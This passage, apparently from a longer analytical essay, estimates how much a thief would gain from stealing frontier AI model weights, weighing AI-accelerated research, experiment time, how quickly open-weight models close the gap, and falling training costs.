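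A thief would have reason to care about both kinds of work. Watching a training run for trouble used to take an experienced engineer, and DeepSeek's engineers relied on that sort of skill when their model's error suddenly jumped. But the thief needs serving code first. A success rate of 25 percent would mean four attempts on average if each attempt were independent, which would be manageable as long as he could tell which one had worked. A program that makes the model slightly worse is harder to catch than one that crashes, as several companies have discovered on their own servers.

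Failures also add up over a longer project. If a study takes five such tasks in a row and the agent succeeds at each 46 percent of the time, it completes all five without help only about 2 percent of the time. With a 79 percent success rate on each task, it would complete all five 31 percent of the time. A person who checks each step can improve these odds a great deal, but only if they know what a good result looks like.

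OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks, so the rates depend on which ones they thought were worth giving to the agents. The agents could also use OpenAI's code and records, and the researchers could correct them. A thief who copied the weights would get the agent without the code, records or researchers, and would need chips to run it. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so 500 researchers at that rate would use $1.2 million worth a day.

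Google DeepMind was more skeptical. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organization.

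AI may have kept the rate of progress steady if each improvement is harder to find than the last, since progress would then have slowed without help. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview published on November 29. The October findings deserve more weight because they rest on measurements, and his remark also suited a company promoting its models. But OpenAI's success rate had doubled in seven months, so both the findings and the remark may soon be out of date.

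The speed of research also depends on how long experiments take. Suppose researchers spend half of a project waiting for chips to train small test models, and AI makes the other half five times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 0.6, of its former time, so it goes only about 1.7 times as fast. A thief with fewer chips than the model's developer would spend more time waiting, so the same model would speed up the thief's research less.

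The extra research a thief gets also depends on how long the stolen model stays better than the best open-weight model, which he could have had for free. If the stolen model makes his work *m* times as fast as the open-weight one would, and keeps that advantage for *L* months, he gains (*m* − 1) × *L* months of research. A speed-up of 1.2 that lasts five months gains him one month. Banerjee imagines the theft of an unreleased model that speeds up AI research fivefold. Over five months, that model would gain him 20 months. He would not necessarily overtake its makers, who would have the same model, but he would get far ahead of other followers.

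Stealing such a model would get around most of the need for tacit knowledge in building the next one. Nothing OpenAI or DeepMind reported in the autumn of 2026 shows a speed-up of that size. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had met its goal of an automated research intern and was still aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A model that needs supervision helps a well-staffed laboratory more than a beginner. Absorptive capacity, which determined how much East German industries could do with stolen documents, would therefore still determine how much a thief could do with a stolen model, though it should matter less as models need less supervision.

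### How soon a stolen model is out of date

Outside estimates of how far the best Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones give an idea of *L*. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*), compared with DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months. For attacks on computer systems, AISI put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten during most of 2025. In December it found the gap roughly unchanged.

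EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a gap of only 93 days on one index. On another index, the model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the test.

Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, and by November anyone could download a model about as good at breaking into networks. A thief who stole Mythos 5 on its release day and needed two months to make his copy reliable would have had an advantage for about three months. Stealing a model before its release would give him a longer advantage. If Chinese developers do owe part of their progress to distillation, then distillation also shortens a thief's lead, because these developers pass on the abilities of American models to anyone who wants them.

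Better training methods reduce the value of a stolen model even if nobody releases an equal one. At the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, matching a model that cost $400 million in computing to train would cost $200 million after eight months, $100 million after 16 and $50 million after two years. Those figures assume that the developer knows the newer methods. Many spread through papers and open-weight models, but some stay secret for a while, and the thief would have to learn those some other way.

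Methods may matter even more than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had usually been too high. 10²⁶ operations is about 33 times what Moonshot used for the first stage of Kimi K2's training, but perhaps within reach of a state or a big company.

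If Kaplan is right, a thief who wants to build better models would gain more from Anthropic's methods than from any one set of its weights. The weights contain the results of past progress, but further progress comes mostly from the places that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed. The thief would also need computing power, which Kaplan called "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding a better algorithm takes many experiments.

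Falling costs also help people who never steal anything. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an ability falls once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More and more groups then find the ability worth acquiring, until there may be too many for governments to police. Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar measures delay this for a limited time, which governments should use to prepare defenses.

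The argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how much time that is. But something similar happened after Hiroshima, when the Soviet Union turned a small project into a full-scale program because it now knew that a bomb would work. Rival companies can learn more than that from a new AI model, because they can question it as soon as it is on sale. By the time a thief has learned enough from a stolen model to build one as good, several companies may have built their own without stealing the weights.
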